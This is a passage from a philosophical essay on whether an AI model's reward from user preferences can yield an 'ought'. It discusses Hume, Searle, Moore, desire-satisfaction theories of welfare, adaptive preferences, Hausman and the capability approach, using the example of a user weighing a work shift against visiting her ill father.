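The proof assumes that "ought" is an ordinary term, not a logical one like "and" or "not". Some logicians give "ought" special rules, in systems called deontic logics. In *Hume on Is and Ought*, Pigden describes a longer proof by the philosopher Gerhard Schurz that covers many of these systems, as long as their rules don't already link facts to duties. In those systems, if purely factual premises led to a conclusion containing "we ought to smite the godless", they would also lead to a parallel conclusion about smiting the godly.

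Pigden considers Hume's thesis true but not profound, since conclusions about hedgehogs also cannot be logically derived from premises that do not mention hedgehogs. The thesis therefore gives no reason to think that moral claims are less factual than others. Footprints in a garden do not logically entail a hedgehog, but they can be good evidence of one to somebody who knows what tracks hedgehogs leave. Preferences might similarly be evidence of what an assistant ought to do. However, a person who doubts the link between footprints and hedgehogs can watch to see which animal leaves them, while there is no equally uncontroversial way to check whether what people prefer matches what ought to be done.

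### Searle's promise

Searle (1964), in *How to Derive "Ought" from "Is"*, argued that facts about promising can lead to an "ought" without any moral premise:

1. Jones says to Smith, "I hereby promise to pay you five dollars."
2. Jones has promised to pay Smith five dollars.
3. Jones has placed himself under an obligation to pay.
4. Jones is under an obligation to pay.
5. Jones ought to pay.

The steps need additional premises, which Searle holds are all either factual or true by definition. For instance, the step from the words to the promise assumes that Jones speaks English, is serious, and is not acting in a play. The step from the promise to the obligation relies only on what promising is. The last two steps also need the condition "other things being equal", because something more important may override a promise.

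The philosophers Thomson and Thomson objected that the condition "other things being equal" hides a moral judgment. If Jones's money could save a relative from destitution, we have to judge whether helping the relative matters more than keeping his promise. Searle's reply was to move the condition into the conclusion, so that it reads "other things being equal, Jones ought to pay". Pigden agrees that this would still be a real moral claim, so if the derivation fails, it must fail somewhere else.

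He thinks the derivation fails because of an objection by R. M. Hare. According to Hare, the derivation shows what Jones ought to do under the rules of promising, much as a chess player in check ought, under the rules of chess, to get out of check. To conclude that Jones morally ought to pay, we must also assume that people morally ought to follow the rules of promising. Searle answers that this objection confuses a question asked within an institution with a question about the institution. He thinks that asking, within the institution of promising, whether one ought to keep one's promises is like asking whether triangles have three sides.

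But people can understand a practice and reject it. In 1793 the philosopher William Godwin argued that a promise never creates a duty by itself, because if the promised act is right we should do it anyway, and if it is wrong we should not do it. Godwin may have been wrong, but he plainly knew what a promise was. Pigden adds the example of a historical duel. The Earl of Winchelsea publicly accused the Duke of Wellington, then prime minister, of plotting against the nation's liberties, and Wellington challenged him. The rules of duelling required Winchelsea to fight or apologise. Most of us can understand those rules without thinking he had a moral duty to obey them. Searle replied that real obligations require consent, which Winchelsea had not given, but Pigden points out that people have often believed they had duties they never agreed to, such as those owed to parents.

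Even if Searle is right about promises, his argument does not apply to Mara's preference. A promise binds the person who makes it, whereas her preference is supposed to bind her assistant. In that respect, her preference is more like Wellington's challenge. If the developer promised customers that the assistant would follow their preferences, the developer would have a reason to build it that way. But the promise would create that obligation, and Mara's preference would only determine what fulfils it.

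### Could "good" just mean "preferred"?

If "good" meant "what people prefer", a fact about preferences would already be a fact about what is good. G. E. Moore's "open question argument" is directed at definitions of this kind. *The Subject-Matter of Ethics*, the first chapter of his *Principia Ethica* (1903), argues that "good" is simple and indefinable. If "good" meant X, asking whether X things are good would be as silly as asking whether bachelors are unmarried, but the question seems sensible for any X we might propose. In a passage reprinted alongside Verbeek's *Moore's Open Question Argument*, Moore says that someone who asks whether a thing is good is in a different state of mind from someone who asks whether it is "pleasant, or desired, or approved". Mara can think "I prefer the shift, but would taking it be good?" without being confused about the words.

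Moore's own example defined good in terms of preferences, as what we desire to desire. On this definition, Mara's desire to work would not make working good if she wished she didn't want to work. Pigden's *Desiring to Desire* traces the definition to a paper that Bertrand Russell read to the Apostles, a secret society, in 1897. Russell concluded that ethics was a branch of psychology, since we could find out what is good by finding out what people desire to desire. Moore objected that we can still wonder whether what we desire to desire is good.

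According to Pigden, the argument needs three premises:

1. For any natural property X, we can sensibly ask whether X things are good.
2. If two expressions mean the same, every competent speaker can see this on reflection.
3. If two words differ in meaning, they stand for different properties.

Philosophers have raised doubts about the last premise since 1970. "Water" and "H₂O" name the same substance, but they differ in meaning, so someone who knew both words could sensibly wonder whether water is H₂O. Similarly, "good" and "what we desire to desire" might be two concepts of one property. The second premise is also doubtful, because if every correct definition were obvious, no definition could be both correct and informative. In 1989 the philosopher David Lewis defended an account close to Russell's, acknowledging that it was the kind Moore had warned against. Pigden thinks a revised version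 of Moore's argument still threatens such accounts when they are offered as definitions, but that would not show that goodness and some fact about preferences are different properties.

So neither Hume's argument nor Moore's rules out the view that value consists in people getting what they prefer. Hume himself based morality on human attitudes. He defined virtue as whatever gives a suitably placed spectator a feeling of approval, and Pigden argues that Hume used this definition to derive the duty to keep promises from facts about what people feel. Someone who thinks preferences make things valuable can similarly derive an "ought" from facts about preferences, as long as they state that view as a premise. They also have to argue for it, because data about preferences don't establish it.

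### Imitating people or starting from principles

Kim, Donaldson and Hooker (2018), in *Mimetic vs Anchored Value Alignment in Artificial Intelligence*, apply Hume's argument to AI. They call value alignment "mimetic" if it imitates human behaviour that bears on values, such as preferences, survey answers or what people write. They call it "anchored" if it ties the machine's behaviour to something valuable in itself, such as honesty, fairness or health. For example, a machine is mimetic if it is as honest as the average person, and anchored if it is programmed to be honest in all but well-known exceptions. "Hybrid" alignment is anchored but also uses data about people.

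Kim and colleagues illustrate the risk of imitation with Tay, a Microsoft chatbot that learned from Twitter users. People sent it racist and misogynistic messages, it began to reply in kind, and Microsoft shut it down. Another research team built a robotic wheelchair that successfully learned to keep to the right by watching pedestrians. Kim and colleagues suggest that it might have learned to jostle people on a crowded New York street. The wheelchair behaved well because the researchers had chosen well-behaved pedestrians for it to learn from.

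A developer could make the inference valid by adding that machines ought to have our values. Kim and colleagues reject this premise because machines that copied us would cheat a little, as most people do. They also call the premise self-defeating, since even humans don't want to have all the values they observe in other humans. In *Grounding Value Alignment with Ethical Principles* (2019), Kim, Donaldson and Hooker add that whole societies have practised and condoned slavery and racism.

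These are good reasons not to build a machine that imitates everybody. They apply less directly to a personal assistant, which is supposed to help its user, not copy her. If Mara sometimes lies to her manager, an assistant that imitates her might learn to lie to Mara, whereas one that promotes her preferences might help her lie to her manager. That is also a problem, but a developer could try to address it by limiting the bridge premise, for example to preferences that don't wrong anyone else. The charge of self-defeat also seems too strong. If people don't want all of each other's values, many of them will reject the premise, but that doesn't make the premise contradict itself.

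An argument can still be bad after a principle is added. Kim and colleagues discuss a voting system built on data from Moral Machine, a website that collected over 30 million answers about whom a self-driving car should save in an accident. They reconstruct the argument behind the system as follows: people gave the most points to saving the passenger; the option with the most points is right; so saving the passenger is right. The argument is valid, but they doubt the second premise. Votes can endorse injustice, as when Pennsylvania's constitutional convention voted 77 to 45 to deny Black men the vote.

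In 2018, Kim and colleagues counted the voting system as a hybrid form of anchored alignment. The following year, in the *Grounding* paper, they questioned whether any method that combines people's preferences can avoid deriving an "ought" from an "is". But by their own definition, an argument avoids that mistake if it includes a normative premise, even a bad one. The voting system has such a premise, and its problem is that the premise may be false.

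The 2019 paper also warns against confusing two meanings of "utility". For classical utilitarians, utility is something valuable in itself, such as happiness, and the right action produces as much of it as possible. The utilities behind the gap of 1.39 between Mara's two replies only represent what she prefers. Maximising them does not make an assistant utilitarian, because Mara may prefer the shift for reasons unrelated to anyone's happiness.

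Kim and colleagues recommend starting from ethical principles and using data to apply them. One of their principles is that a person's reasons for an action must be consistent with everyone acting on the same reasons. Someone who steals a watch because he wants it and can get away with it violates this principle. If everyone did the same, shops would tighten their security, and he could no longer get away with it. Surveys can help us apply the principle, although they are not its source. In some places, drivers push into moving traffic without waiting for a gap, and this works because others expect it and make room. In other places, people consider it wrong. A survey of local drivers can therefore help establish whether pushing in satisfies the principle.

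Preferences can be evidence in the same way. If an assistant ought to improve its user's welfare, then her preferences are a rough guide to what would improve it. Mara's picks would matter under that principle, but a developer would still have to defend the principle and could not defend it by collecting more picks.

### Does assuming a framework only move the gap?

Spizzirri (2026), in *The Specification Trap*, doubts that adding a normative framework solves the problem. He argues that no fixed target, whether a reward model, a list of principles or an estimate of someone's utilities, is enough to keep an increasingly capable AI system aligned. He gives three reasons. Data about behaviour can't establish what ought to be done. Human values are plural and sometimes can't be measured on a common scale, as the philosopher Isaiah Berlin argued. And an AI system changes the world it operates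 in, so ideas such as "consent" may come to mean something its designers did not foresee. In Spizzirri's account, a target becomes inadequate when it stops changing in response to the activity it governs.

Spizzirri considers the reply that a developer could assume a normative framework and use data only to fill in the details. In "assistance games", for example, the system assumes that a person has an unknown utility function and learns about it by interacting with her. He objects that this "relocates the is-ought gap rather than crossing it", because the assumption that human values take the form of a utility function is a normative commitment disguised as a modelling choice.

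Spizzirri is right that the framework contains a normative premise that the data do not support, but every argument for an "ought" contains such a premise. The argument that doctors should ask for consent before operating, for instance, relies on the premise that patients have a say over their own bodies. If needing such a premise were a defect, all ethical reasoning would be defective, including Spizzirri's own case for "open" systems that keep revising their values through contact with human moral discussion. He acknowledges that openness does not solve the is-ought problem, and that nothing can. A critic therefore has to show that a framework's normative premise is a bad one, not just that the framework has one.

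Spizzirri does offer an argument of this kind, but it depends on Berlin rather than Hume. A utility function places every option on a single scale. If Mara's duty to her father and her need for money have no common measure, a single scale misrepresents her situation. This is a serious objection to assistance games, though its success depends on whether Berlin was right. It applies to the description of Mara's values, before anyone says what the assistant ought to do. Someone could accept the descriptive claim that people have utility functions and reject the normative claim that a system ought to maximise them, or the reverse.

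Developers can also keep several objectives separate instead of combining them into one score. Spizzirri replies that the system must still choose what to do, so it must weigh the objectives against each other, pick arbitrarily, or ask a human every time. But he says his open systems would face the same choice and would settle it case by case, in a way they could later revise, which is "all that humans manage". The need to choose therefore doesn't count against using several objectives. His remaining objection is that a closed system fixes its way of choosing in advance.

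Spizzirri is more convincing about updates. Some developers hope to keep a system aligned by retraining it often on new preferences, but he points out that newer data still only describe behaviour. If Mara's assistant updated its scores every night, they would reflect her current preferences more accurately, but the assistant would still need the same bridge premise.

### What Mara ought to do and what her assistant ought to do

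A developer who accepts the need for a bridge premise can still choose the wrong one, because two different claims are easy to confuse:

- **The user premise:** Mara ought to pursue what she prefers.
- **The assistant premise:** Mara's assistant ought to promote what she prefers.

The user premise has some appeal, at least when nobody else has a claim on Mara. It is her life, and a person who never acted on her own preferences would seem irrational. But the assistant premise does not follow from it. In his 1989 paper, Pigden suggests that the "ought" in "ought to do" is a relation between an agent and an act. Both differ here, since the user premise is about Mara taking the shift and the assistant premise is about the assistant urging her to take it.

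Suppose Mara and her colleague Tom both want the only shift left on Sunday, and both use the same assistant. Perhaps each of them ought to try to get it, just as each player in a chess game ought to try to win. But if the assistant ought to promote whatever each user ought to pursue, then it ought to get the shift for both of them, which is impossible. It needs a rule for deciding between them, such as first come, first served, or priority for whoever needs the money more, and the user premise does not provide one.

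The inference can fail even when there is no competition. Suppose Mara ought to apologise to her father for the visits she has missed, and wants to. It doesn't follow that her assistant ought to send him an apology, since part of the point is that it comes from her. It also doesn't follow that the assistant ought to keep reminding her.

The assistant premise can also be true when the user premise is false. A librarian ought to fetch the novel a student asks for, even if the student ought to be revising for an exam. Similarly, Mara might be wrong to work on Sunday while her assistant ought to book the shift anyway, because the decision is hers.

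The assistant premise therefore needs its own defence. Someone might argue that getting what she prefers is good for Mara, that she endorses her preferences on reflection, or that respect for her requires the assistant to follow them. They would also have to say which of Mara's attitudes counts and what "promote" means. Several targets on Gabriel's list, such as expressed intentions and informed preferences, would each give a different version of the premise. Mara's preference might justify including the shift in a list of options, but the assistant would need a stronger justification to urge it every time, and a stronger one still to book it without asking her.

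## Is it good for people to get what they prefer?

Someone might defend the assistant premise by appealing to Mara's own good:

1. Mara prefers the shift to the visit.
2. A person's life goes better when she gets what she prefers.
3. An assistant ought to do what makes its user's life go better.
4. Therefore, Mara's assistant ought to promote the shift.

Premise 3 needs limits, since helping Mara might wrong her father. Premise 2 is a claim about well-being, which the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Well-Being* describes as what is ultimately good for a person, not just useful for getting something else. Hedonists think well-being consists in pleasure. Objective list theorists think some things, such as friendship and knowledge, are good for people whether or not they want them. Desire theorists think well-being consists in getting what one wants, so they have the most direct reason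 to accept premise 2. A hedonist could accept it only as a rule of thumb, if people mostly prefer what they will enjoy.

### The desire theory

In the simplest version of the theory, which Heathwood (2014) sets out in *Desire-Fulfillment Theory*, it is good for a person when something she wants to be the case is the case, and bad for her when it isn't. The stronger the desire, the more she gains or loses. She doesn't have to feel satisfied, because a desire is satisfied when the facts match it, like a condition in a contract.

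The theory is attractive because it ties a person's good to what that person wants. The philosopher Peter Railton wrote in 1986 that whatever is good for someone must be something she would find attractive to some degree, at least if she were rational and aware. Suppose a friend buys Mara a season ticket to the opera, which bores her and always will. It is hard to see how the ticket benefits her, however great the music is. Desire theorists can also explain why friendship and knowledge seem good for everybody, since almost everybody wants them. They conclude that friendship would not benefit the rare person who has no interest in it at all, and Heathwood finds this at least as plausible as the opposite view.

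Economists came to the theory by a different route. In 1920 A. C. Pigou held that welfare consists in states of mind, and proposed measuring it indirectly through people's desires. Later welfare economists dropped the states of mind and treated satisfying preferences as welfare itself, rather than as evidence of it.

### Cases where satisfaction does not seem to help

People want some things only as a means to something else. Heathwood imagines a woman who wants snow in the mountains only for her skiing trip. If she has to cancel the trip, the snow does her no good. Desire theorists therefore usually count only what people want for its own sake. Few people want a shift for its own sake, so on this version Mara benefits from what the pay or the promotion brings her. Her ten picks between replies contain no information about that.

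Other desires rest on mistakes. Heathwood's example is a man who longs for a slice of cherry pie but doesn't know he has developed a severe allergy to cherries. He wants the pie for its own sake, so the restriction does not exclude his desire. Heathwood replies that eating the pie is good in itself for him but bad for him overall, because it will frustrate many of his later desires, such as the desire not to feel sick. That reply saves the desire theory but weakens the argument about Mara's assistant, because even if the theory is true, the assistant can't conclude from one strong desire that satisfying it would be best for her.

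The same gap appears when people want something for somebody else. Suppose Mara, fully informed of the consequences, gives up pay she badly needs because she most wants to sit with her father. If getting what she most wants is always best for her, she has sacrificed nothing, which seems absurd. Heathwood answers that she can satisfy her strongest desire and still end up with less satisfaction in total, because losing the pay frustrates so many of her other desires. A desire theorist who accepts this answer must reject premise 2 as a rule about single choices.

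Derek Parfit's *Reasons and Persons* (1984) contains another counterexample. Parfit meets a stranger who seems to have a fatal disease, and he strongly wants the stranger to recover. The stranger does recover, but Parfit never meets him again or hears about it. The simple theory implies that the recovery makes Parfit's own life go better, which he finds implausible. The philosopher Mark Overvold proposed counting only desires for things that could not happen unless the person existed at the time. This excludes the stranger's recovery, but also a fan's hope that her team will win and Mara's hope that her father will get well. Heathwood has suggested requiring that the person be aware that she has got what she wanted. But this implies that a woman whose husband secretly has an affair is no worse off if she never finds out, and some philosophers think she is worse off.

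In the other case, Parfit offers to inject you with an addictive drug. You will wake every morning with an extremely strong desire for another dose, and he will always supply one. If each morning's desire has a strength of 10, and your unsatisfied wish not to be an addict has a strength of 4, every day adds 10 − 4 = 6 to your total. A theory that adds up satisfactions therefore implies that you should accept, but Parfit thinks few people would. An AI system that could create desires and then satisfy them would also score well under this theory.

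Parfit prefers to count only a person's desires about her life as a whole. But some people never form any, and it isn't obvious that such desires should always take priority over narrower ones when they conflict. Another response separates what truly appeals to someone from what she is disposed to pursue. An addict reaches for the drug every morning, but it may not truly appeal to him. If only true appeal matters to welfare, choices are a poor measure of welfare, because they show what a person is disposed to pursue.

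Desires also change. Someone may want for years to go skydiving on her fortieth birthday, then dread it when the day comes. It seems better for her to stay on the ground, however long she held the earlier desire. The philosopher R. M. Hare therefore counted only people's desires about the time at which they have them. If he was right, Mara's recorded picks matter only as clues to what she wants now.

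### Wanting less because there is less to have

An adaptive preference is one a person forms by adjusting to limited or unjust options. The philosopher Jon Elster took the idea from the fable of the fox who cannot reach some grapes and decides they are sour. Elster distinguished adaptive preferences from those people form by deliberately training themselves to want what they can get, because the fox doesn't notice that he has changed his mind.

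Amartya Sen, an economist and philosopher, argued that people in long-term poverty often learn to take pleasure in small mercies, so their satisfaction hides how little they have. He cited a health survey near Calcutta in 1944, the year after the Bengal famine. Nearly half the widowers described their health as poor or indifferent. Hardly any widows did, even though they were a notably deprived group. The philosopher Martha Nussbaum described Jayamma, a woman in Kerala who carried bricks at a kiln for decades. The men earned more and could be promoted to easier work, but Jayamma did not complain, because she thought this was how things were.

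If people like Jayamma want only what they have, the simple desire theory implies that they are doing well. The philosopher H. E. Baber replies that many of them would rather have something better. A woman who takes the best of several bad options may still prefer a good option that nobody offers her. If she does, she has an unsatisfied preference, so the desire theory can explain why she is badly off.

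Baber's reply works if Mara takes shifts because her manager punishes refusals, since she would rather be free to say no. But it fails if she has said yes for so long that she no longer considers refusing and would say she is content. Yet some adaptation is healthy. A runner who loses a leg and comes to love swimming has also adjusted to fewer options, and that is no reason to discount his love of swimming. To distinguish his case from Jayamma's, we need a view about which limits are unjust or which changes of mind are sound, and we cannot get that view from the strength of their desires.

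### Railton's adviser

The usual fix is to count only informed preferences. *Subjectivism and Idealization* (Sobel 2009) illustrates why with a woman who desperately wants to marry her high-school sweetheart, although they are incompatible and the marriage would be unhappy. She would presumably not want the marriage if she knew this.

However, what we would want if we were fully informed may not be good for us as we are. The philosopher James Griffin pointed out that he might want caviar if he fully appreciated it, but that giving it to him now would not benefit him, because he has not acquired the taste. Railton's version avoids this problem by treating the informed self as an adviser. On his account, what is good for Griffin is what a fully informed and rational Griffin would want the actual Griffin to want or pursue, given the actual Griffin's situation. The adviser might want caviar himself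 but not recommend it to the actual Griffin.

Mara's adviser would know how ill her father is, what the shift would lead to, and how each choice would feel to her afterwards. Heathwood raises the worry that such an adviser might despise her for her ignorance and wish her ill. We could stipulate that the adviser wants only what is good for Mara, but that would make the account circular, since it was meant to explain what is good for her.

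Sobel (1994), in *Full Information Accounts of Well-Being*, argues that the whole approach is unworkable. To compare all the lives a person could lead, the adviser must know what each is like from the inside, and a written description would not be enough. But living one life changes how a person experiences the next. Suppose somebody grows up in a strict religious village and never learns of any alternative. An adviser who remembers a thousand other lives can't experience that life as the villager does. If she forgets the others first, she can experience it, but she can't compare it with them at the same time. If her memories all return at the end, it is unclear why her judgement then should be better than those she made along the way.

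In 1995, Connie Rosati questioned whether an adviser who could appreciate every kind of life would have authority over the person she advises. Appreciating different lives requires different temperaments, such as a taste for solitude or a love of risk, so the adviser would have to be very unlike that person. Mara could reasonably ask why this stranger's recommendation should settle what is good for her. The philosopher David Enoch asks why someone who thinks that our attitudes make things good should want to correct those attitudes at all.

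Sobel's and Rosati's objections are strongest against the claim that one informed ranking of all possible lives *makes* one of them best. They are weaker against a more modest use of information. Mara's adviser would need to know about a shift and a visit, not a thousand lives. Fumagalli (2025), in *A Defence of Informed Preference Satisfaction Theories of Welfare*, defends a modest version that requires accurate information about the available options and a fair degree of consistency, but not complete knowledge or unlimited powers of reasoning. This version is easier to believe, but someone has to decide how much information is enough, and the answer may vary with the person and the choice. For example, if Mara needs to know her father's diagnosis, she may or may not also need to know how people in her position usually feel about such choices ten years later.

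### When a person's choices conflict

Economists have to compare policies using choices that often contradict each other. Infante, Lecouteux and Sugden (2016), in *Preference purification and the inner rational agent*, discuss an experiment with coffee mugs. The experimenters asked some students to choose between a mug and various sums of money. They gave other students a mug and asked whether they would sell it for the same sums. Every student would leave with either a mug or money, so only the wording differed, but the median chooser valued the mug at $3.12 and the median seller at $7.12. Being told that the mug is already yours is hardly a good reason to value it more than twice as much, but we can't tell from this whether $7.12 is too high or $3.12 is too low.

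In *Beyond Revealed Preference*, Bernheim and Rangel (2008) propose a way to respect people's choices without guessing at the desires behind them. They describe each choice situation by its set of options, X, and an "ancillary condition", d, which is a circumstance that may affect the choice but a planner treats as irrelevant to welfare, such as the wording or the time of choosing. Roughly, they rank x above y only if the person never chooses y when x is available.

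Mara's ten picks fail this test because she picked the visit twice when the shift was available. Her assistant's reward model ranks one option above the other only because it follows the majority of her picks. Bernheim and Rangel consider a similar rule, which disregards rare exceptions, and find two problems with it. Different ways of counting how often someone chooses something can give different answers, and a person may decide best in a rare circumstance. For example, Mara might have picked the visit on the only two days when she had just spoken to her father's doctor.

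The test can give more verdicts if we exclude some choices. Bernheim and Rangel would exclude "suspect" choices, in which the person misunderstood her options. For example, American visitors to Britain often look only to the left before stepping into the road, and some are injured or killed. We don't infer from this that they wanted to walk into traffic. A brain scan or a simple test of what the person knew can show that a choice is suspect, so in such cases the decision to exclude it rests mainly on facts.

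Many conflicts between a person's own preferences involve no misunderstanding of the facts. Suppose that every Wednesday Mara tells her assistant to keep Sunday free for her father, but every Sunday morning, when her manager messages her about a shift, she tells it to book the shift instead. On both days, she knows the pay, the hours and her father's condition.

| Choices that count | Ranking |
|---|---|
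| Wednesday's and Sunday's | None |
| Wednesday's only | The visit above the shift |
| Sunday's only | The shift above the visit |

One could argue for Wednesday because Mara is calm then and no message is waiting for an answer, or for Sunday because only then does she feel how much she needs the money. Bernheim and Rangel describe the same dispute about choosing in advance and choosing in the moment, and they accept that choice patterns alone cannot resolve it. We might ask Mara in advance which of her choices to trust, but her answer would be one more choice made at a distance, so it could not show that distance improves her judgement. Excluding either choice requires a normative judgement about which state of mind should have authority over her Sundays. Bernheim and Rangel are inclined to keep both choices and accept that there is no ranking, which would leave the assistant with no basis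 in her welfare for urging either.

Other behavioural economists hope to recover what a person would choose with full information, complete attention, unlimited cognitive abilities and perfect self-control. Infante and colleagues call this project "preference purification" and argue that it assumes a perfectly rational agent inside each of us, trapped in a faulty psychological shell. They give the example of Joe, who takes either cake or fruit in a cafeteria, depending on which is displayed more prominently. They compare him with an imaginary SuperReasoner, who has Joe's feelings but unlimited intelligence, knowledge and self-control. SuperReasoner knows exactly how healthy the fruit is and how much he would enjoy the cake. These facts may still not settle which is better, and he also feels Joe's inclination toward whichever is more prominent. Acting on that inclination breaks no rule of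 reasoning, so he too might choose by position. If so, Joe has no purified preference between cake and fruit to recover.

Beck (2023), in *The Econ within or the Econ above?*, replies that purification doesn't need an inner agent if we ask only whether a person's preferences are consistent, not what reasoning produced them. Fumagalli agrees, and adds that conflicting choices can still set bounds on what an option is worth to a person. If a student values a mug at $3 or $7 depending on the wording, she plausibly gains by buying it for $2 and loses by buying it for $8. These replies show that economists can often say something useful about welfare without positing an inner agent. But they don't provide a ranking of options when SuperReasoner has none, and Mara's choice on Sunday may be such a case.

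### Hausman's conditions

In *Preference Satisfaction and Welfare*, Hausman (2012) rejects premise 2 even for informed and rational preferences. On his evidential view, a person's preferences are evidence of what is good for them only when those preferences are self-interested, well-informed and undistorted.

Hausman also has a strict definition of preference. Someone prefers x to y if she ranks x higher after considering everything she thinks is relevant to their value. The assistant does not know which of Mara's possible histories is true, so it has to check the preference it inferred against each requirement.

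| Requirement | What it would take | What the ten picks establish |
|---|---|---|
| A real preference | Mara has weighed everything she thinks relevant | She chose between replies, perhaps for their tone or length |
| Self-interested | She is judging what is good for her | Nothing, since she may be paying for her father's care |
| Well-informed | She knows how ill he is and what the shift will lead to | Nothing, unless the replies told her |
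| Undistorted | Her ranking does not come from flaws such as inertia, inattention, short-sightedness or conformity | Very little, since habit would also produce a steady pattern |

The picks alone therefore do not show the shift is better for Mara. The assistant could get better evidence by telling her what it knows about her father's condition, asking for whose sake she would work the shift, and letting her reconsider. If she still chose the shift for her own sake, the assistant would have a defensible reason, on Hausman's account, to think the shift is good for her.

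Fumagalli objects that the account applies only to a narrow range of cases, citing Hausman's admission that people often fail to meet all the conditions together. Sarch (2015) adds that someone still has to show that self-interested preferences are reliable enough evidence, or at least the best we have. These limits are a real problem for an economist who must evaluate a policy for millions of strangers. They matter less to an assistant that can talk to Mara, although it would have to ask her questions that a system trained only on her choices doesn't need to ask.

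### Benefit as capability

London and Heidari (2023), in *Beneficent Intelligence*, start from what people are able to do and be, instead of what they prefer. They draw on Sen and Nussbaum's capability approach, and call the things a person does or is, such as reading or being in good health, her "functionings". They write:

b = f(x; s, c)

Here x stands for a person's resources, including money and information, s for the conditions of her society, and c for her own characteristics, such as her health and skills. The function f is the way she uses her resources, and b is the set of functionings that results. Her freedom consists of every b she could reach by choosing differently. Mara might make the same ten picks whether she could safely refuse a shift or would lose her job for refusing, but she would not have the same freedom in both cases.

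London and Heidari hold that everybody is entitled to a minimum level of basic capabilities. They use Nussbaum's list of ten, which includes bodily health, affiliation, play and control over one's environment. On their view, an AI system seriously wrongs someone if it leaves her with no way of living that meets all the minimums. Being content would not lower Jayamma's minimums. A desire theorist could object that an ability she will never want to use does nothing for her. London and Heidari can reply that the minimum is an entitlement, not a measure of how well her life is going. They base it on an interest they think all people share in being able to form, pursue and revise a plan of life. This is also a normative premise, but it does not depend on what Jayamma has learned to want.

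Above the minimum, a person's own values determine what benefits her. London and Heidari distinguish her considered, well-informed values from her "mundane" preferences, such as a strong desire she acts on without thinking about what matters to her. Following a mundane preference is harmless when she picks a pencil, but they call it a breakdown in agency when the choice is very important and the preference conflicts with her values. They also allow a person's values to have several dimensions that she does not combine into one score.

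Suppose Mara rates her options from 0 to 10 for her career and her family. The shift gets (7, 3) and an unpaid day with her father gets (4, 8). Each is better in one respect, so her values do not rank them, and an assistant that always urged the shift would be imposing a ranking she does not have. Now suppose her employer offers paid family leave that would not hurt her standing at work, and she rates a paid visit (6, 8). That is better for her career than the unpaid visit and just as good for her family, though the shift is still better for her career. The assistant could give her a better way to spend the day with her father by telling her about the leave, without deciding whether she prefers work to family.

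Mara might still choose to work. London and Heidari discuss a person who is free to take time off but works long hours because the job fulfils her, and they conclude that respect for her plan of life counts against forcing her to rest. Applying their account therefore still requires knowing what Mara values on reflection, which raises the difficulties with informed preferences again. London and Heidari do not currently intend developers to turn their model into software that checks these criteria automatically, and they expect any attempt to face serious ethical and technical problems.

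## Do the values a person endorses on reflection become norms?

On Wednesdays Mara tells her assistant to keep Sunday free for her father, but on Sundays she tells it to book her a work shift that day. Her choices alone can't settle which request should take priority, so someone might ask which one she endorses on reflection. Several philosophers think reflection can turn something a person happens to want into something she ought to pursue. If they are right, a developer may not need an outside norm, because Mara would supply one herself.

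### Wanting to want

Harry Frankfurt's 1971 paper on free will is the usual starting point. He distinguished first-order desires to do things from second-order desires to have certain desires. A person's will is the desire that moves her to act. As Sider explains in *Frankfurt's Compatibilism*, a set of lecture notes, someone has a "second-order volition" when she wants a particular desire to be her will, and Frankfurt called a person with no such volitions a "wanton". To show that someone can have a second-order desire without a second-order volition, Frankfurt described a doctor who treats drug addicts and wants to feel their craving so that he can understand them, but doesn't want it to make him take the drug.

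An addict who hates his addiction, one who is glad of it and one who has never thought about it may all take the same dose. Similarly, Mara could make the same ten picks whether she is glad that money moves her, wishes that it didn't, or has never thought about it.

Frankfurt wanted to explain which desires are a person's own, but that explanation doesn't yet establish what anyone ought to do. The contented addict has a second-order volition to act on his desire for the drug, but that hardly shows that he ought to take it.

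In *Free Agency*, Watson (1975) objected that a second-order desire is just one more desire in the conflict. If wanting the shift gives Mara's choice no special authority, it is hard to see why wanting to want it should. We could ask whether she endorses her second-order desire, but then we could ask the same about her third-order one. Frankfurt thought a person could stop this regress by committing herself decisively to one desire. Watson replied that stopping there is arbitrary unless something explains why that commitment should settle the conflict.

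Watson's own proposal separates valuing from desiring. He imagines a mother with a sudden urge to drown her screaming child in the bath. She gives the urge no weight because she sees nothing in its favour. On his view, a person's values are the principles and ends that she would say make up a good and defensible life when she is calm and honest with herself. Mara would ask whether the shift is worth taking, not whether she wants to want it. This is an improvement, since a judgement can rest on reasons and can be mistaken. But Mara can calmly judge that a way of life is defensible when it isn't.

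### Lewis's definition

David Lewis proposed in *Dispositional theories of value* (1989) that values are exactly the things we would tend to value under ideal conditions. He then had to say what valuing is, which conditions are ideal and who "we" are.

For Lewis, to value something is to desire to desire it, which is similar to Russell's definition of good. Conditions are ideal when a person has the fullest possible imaginative acquaintance with the thing. Mara would have to imagine all of a day at her father's bedside, including the boredom, to find out whether she values it. Lewis uses "we" to mean the speaker and people with similar dispositions. He accepted that if people would still differ under ideal conditions, something that is a value for some of them may not be one for others.

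Watson's objection applies to the desiring, so the account has to rely mostly on the imagining. Mark Twain's *Huckleberry Finn*, which the philosopher Jonathan Bennett discussed in 1974, is a good test. Huck helps Jim escape from slavery while believing that he is doing something wicked to Jim's owner. He writes a letter telling her where Jim is, then tears it up and expects to go to hell for it. His principles favour the owner, but the sympathy he regards as a weakness is the better guide. An assistant that followed Huck's endorsed values and treated his sympathy as noise would have sent the letter.

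Lewis's definition might give the right answer here, because Huck might change his mind if he fully imagined slavery from Jim's side. But someone else might imagine it just as fully and be unmoved, or enjoy the thought.

### Korsgaard on reflection and obligation

In *The Sources of Normativity*, Korsgaard (1992) tries to show that reflection rules out such a person. People are aware of their impulses and can step back from them. When Mara feels inclined to take the shift, she can ask whether that inclination is a reason to take it, and until she answers, it doesn't settle what she will do. She answers by appealing to a "practical identity", a description under which she values herself, such as daughter or reliable colleague. Each identity rules out some actions, and on Korsgaard's account Mara has an obligation not to do what would mean giving up an identity she lives by.

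An identity such as "reliable colleague" is optional, so Korsgaard needs something that isn't. Her argument runs roughly as follows:

1. A reflective being can act only if she has reasons.
2. She can have reasons only if she has some practical identity.
3. She needs a practical identity because she is human, that is, a reflective animal.
4. So if she acts at all, she must value her own humanity.

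Korsgaard adds that reasons are public by nature, so that someone who values her own humanity must value other people's too.

Nagel (1996), in *Universality and the Reflective Self*, asks why the reflective self has to decide anything instead of just watching, why it must decide on the basis of general reasons, and how it determines what those reasons are. He doubts that identity answers the last question. Someone who accepts death rather than betray others to killers may say that he couldn't have lived with himself otherwise. But he couldn't have lived with himself because the betrayal would have been wrong, so his self-image isn't the basic explanation. Similarly, Mara's reason to visit her father is that he is ill. If she went to protect her picture of herself as a good daughter, she would be going for the wrong reason.

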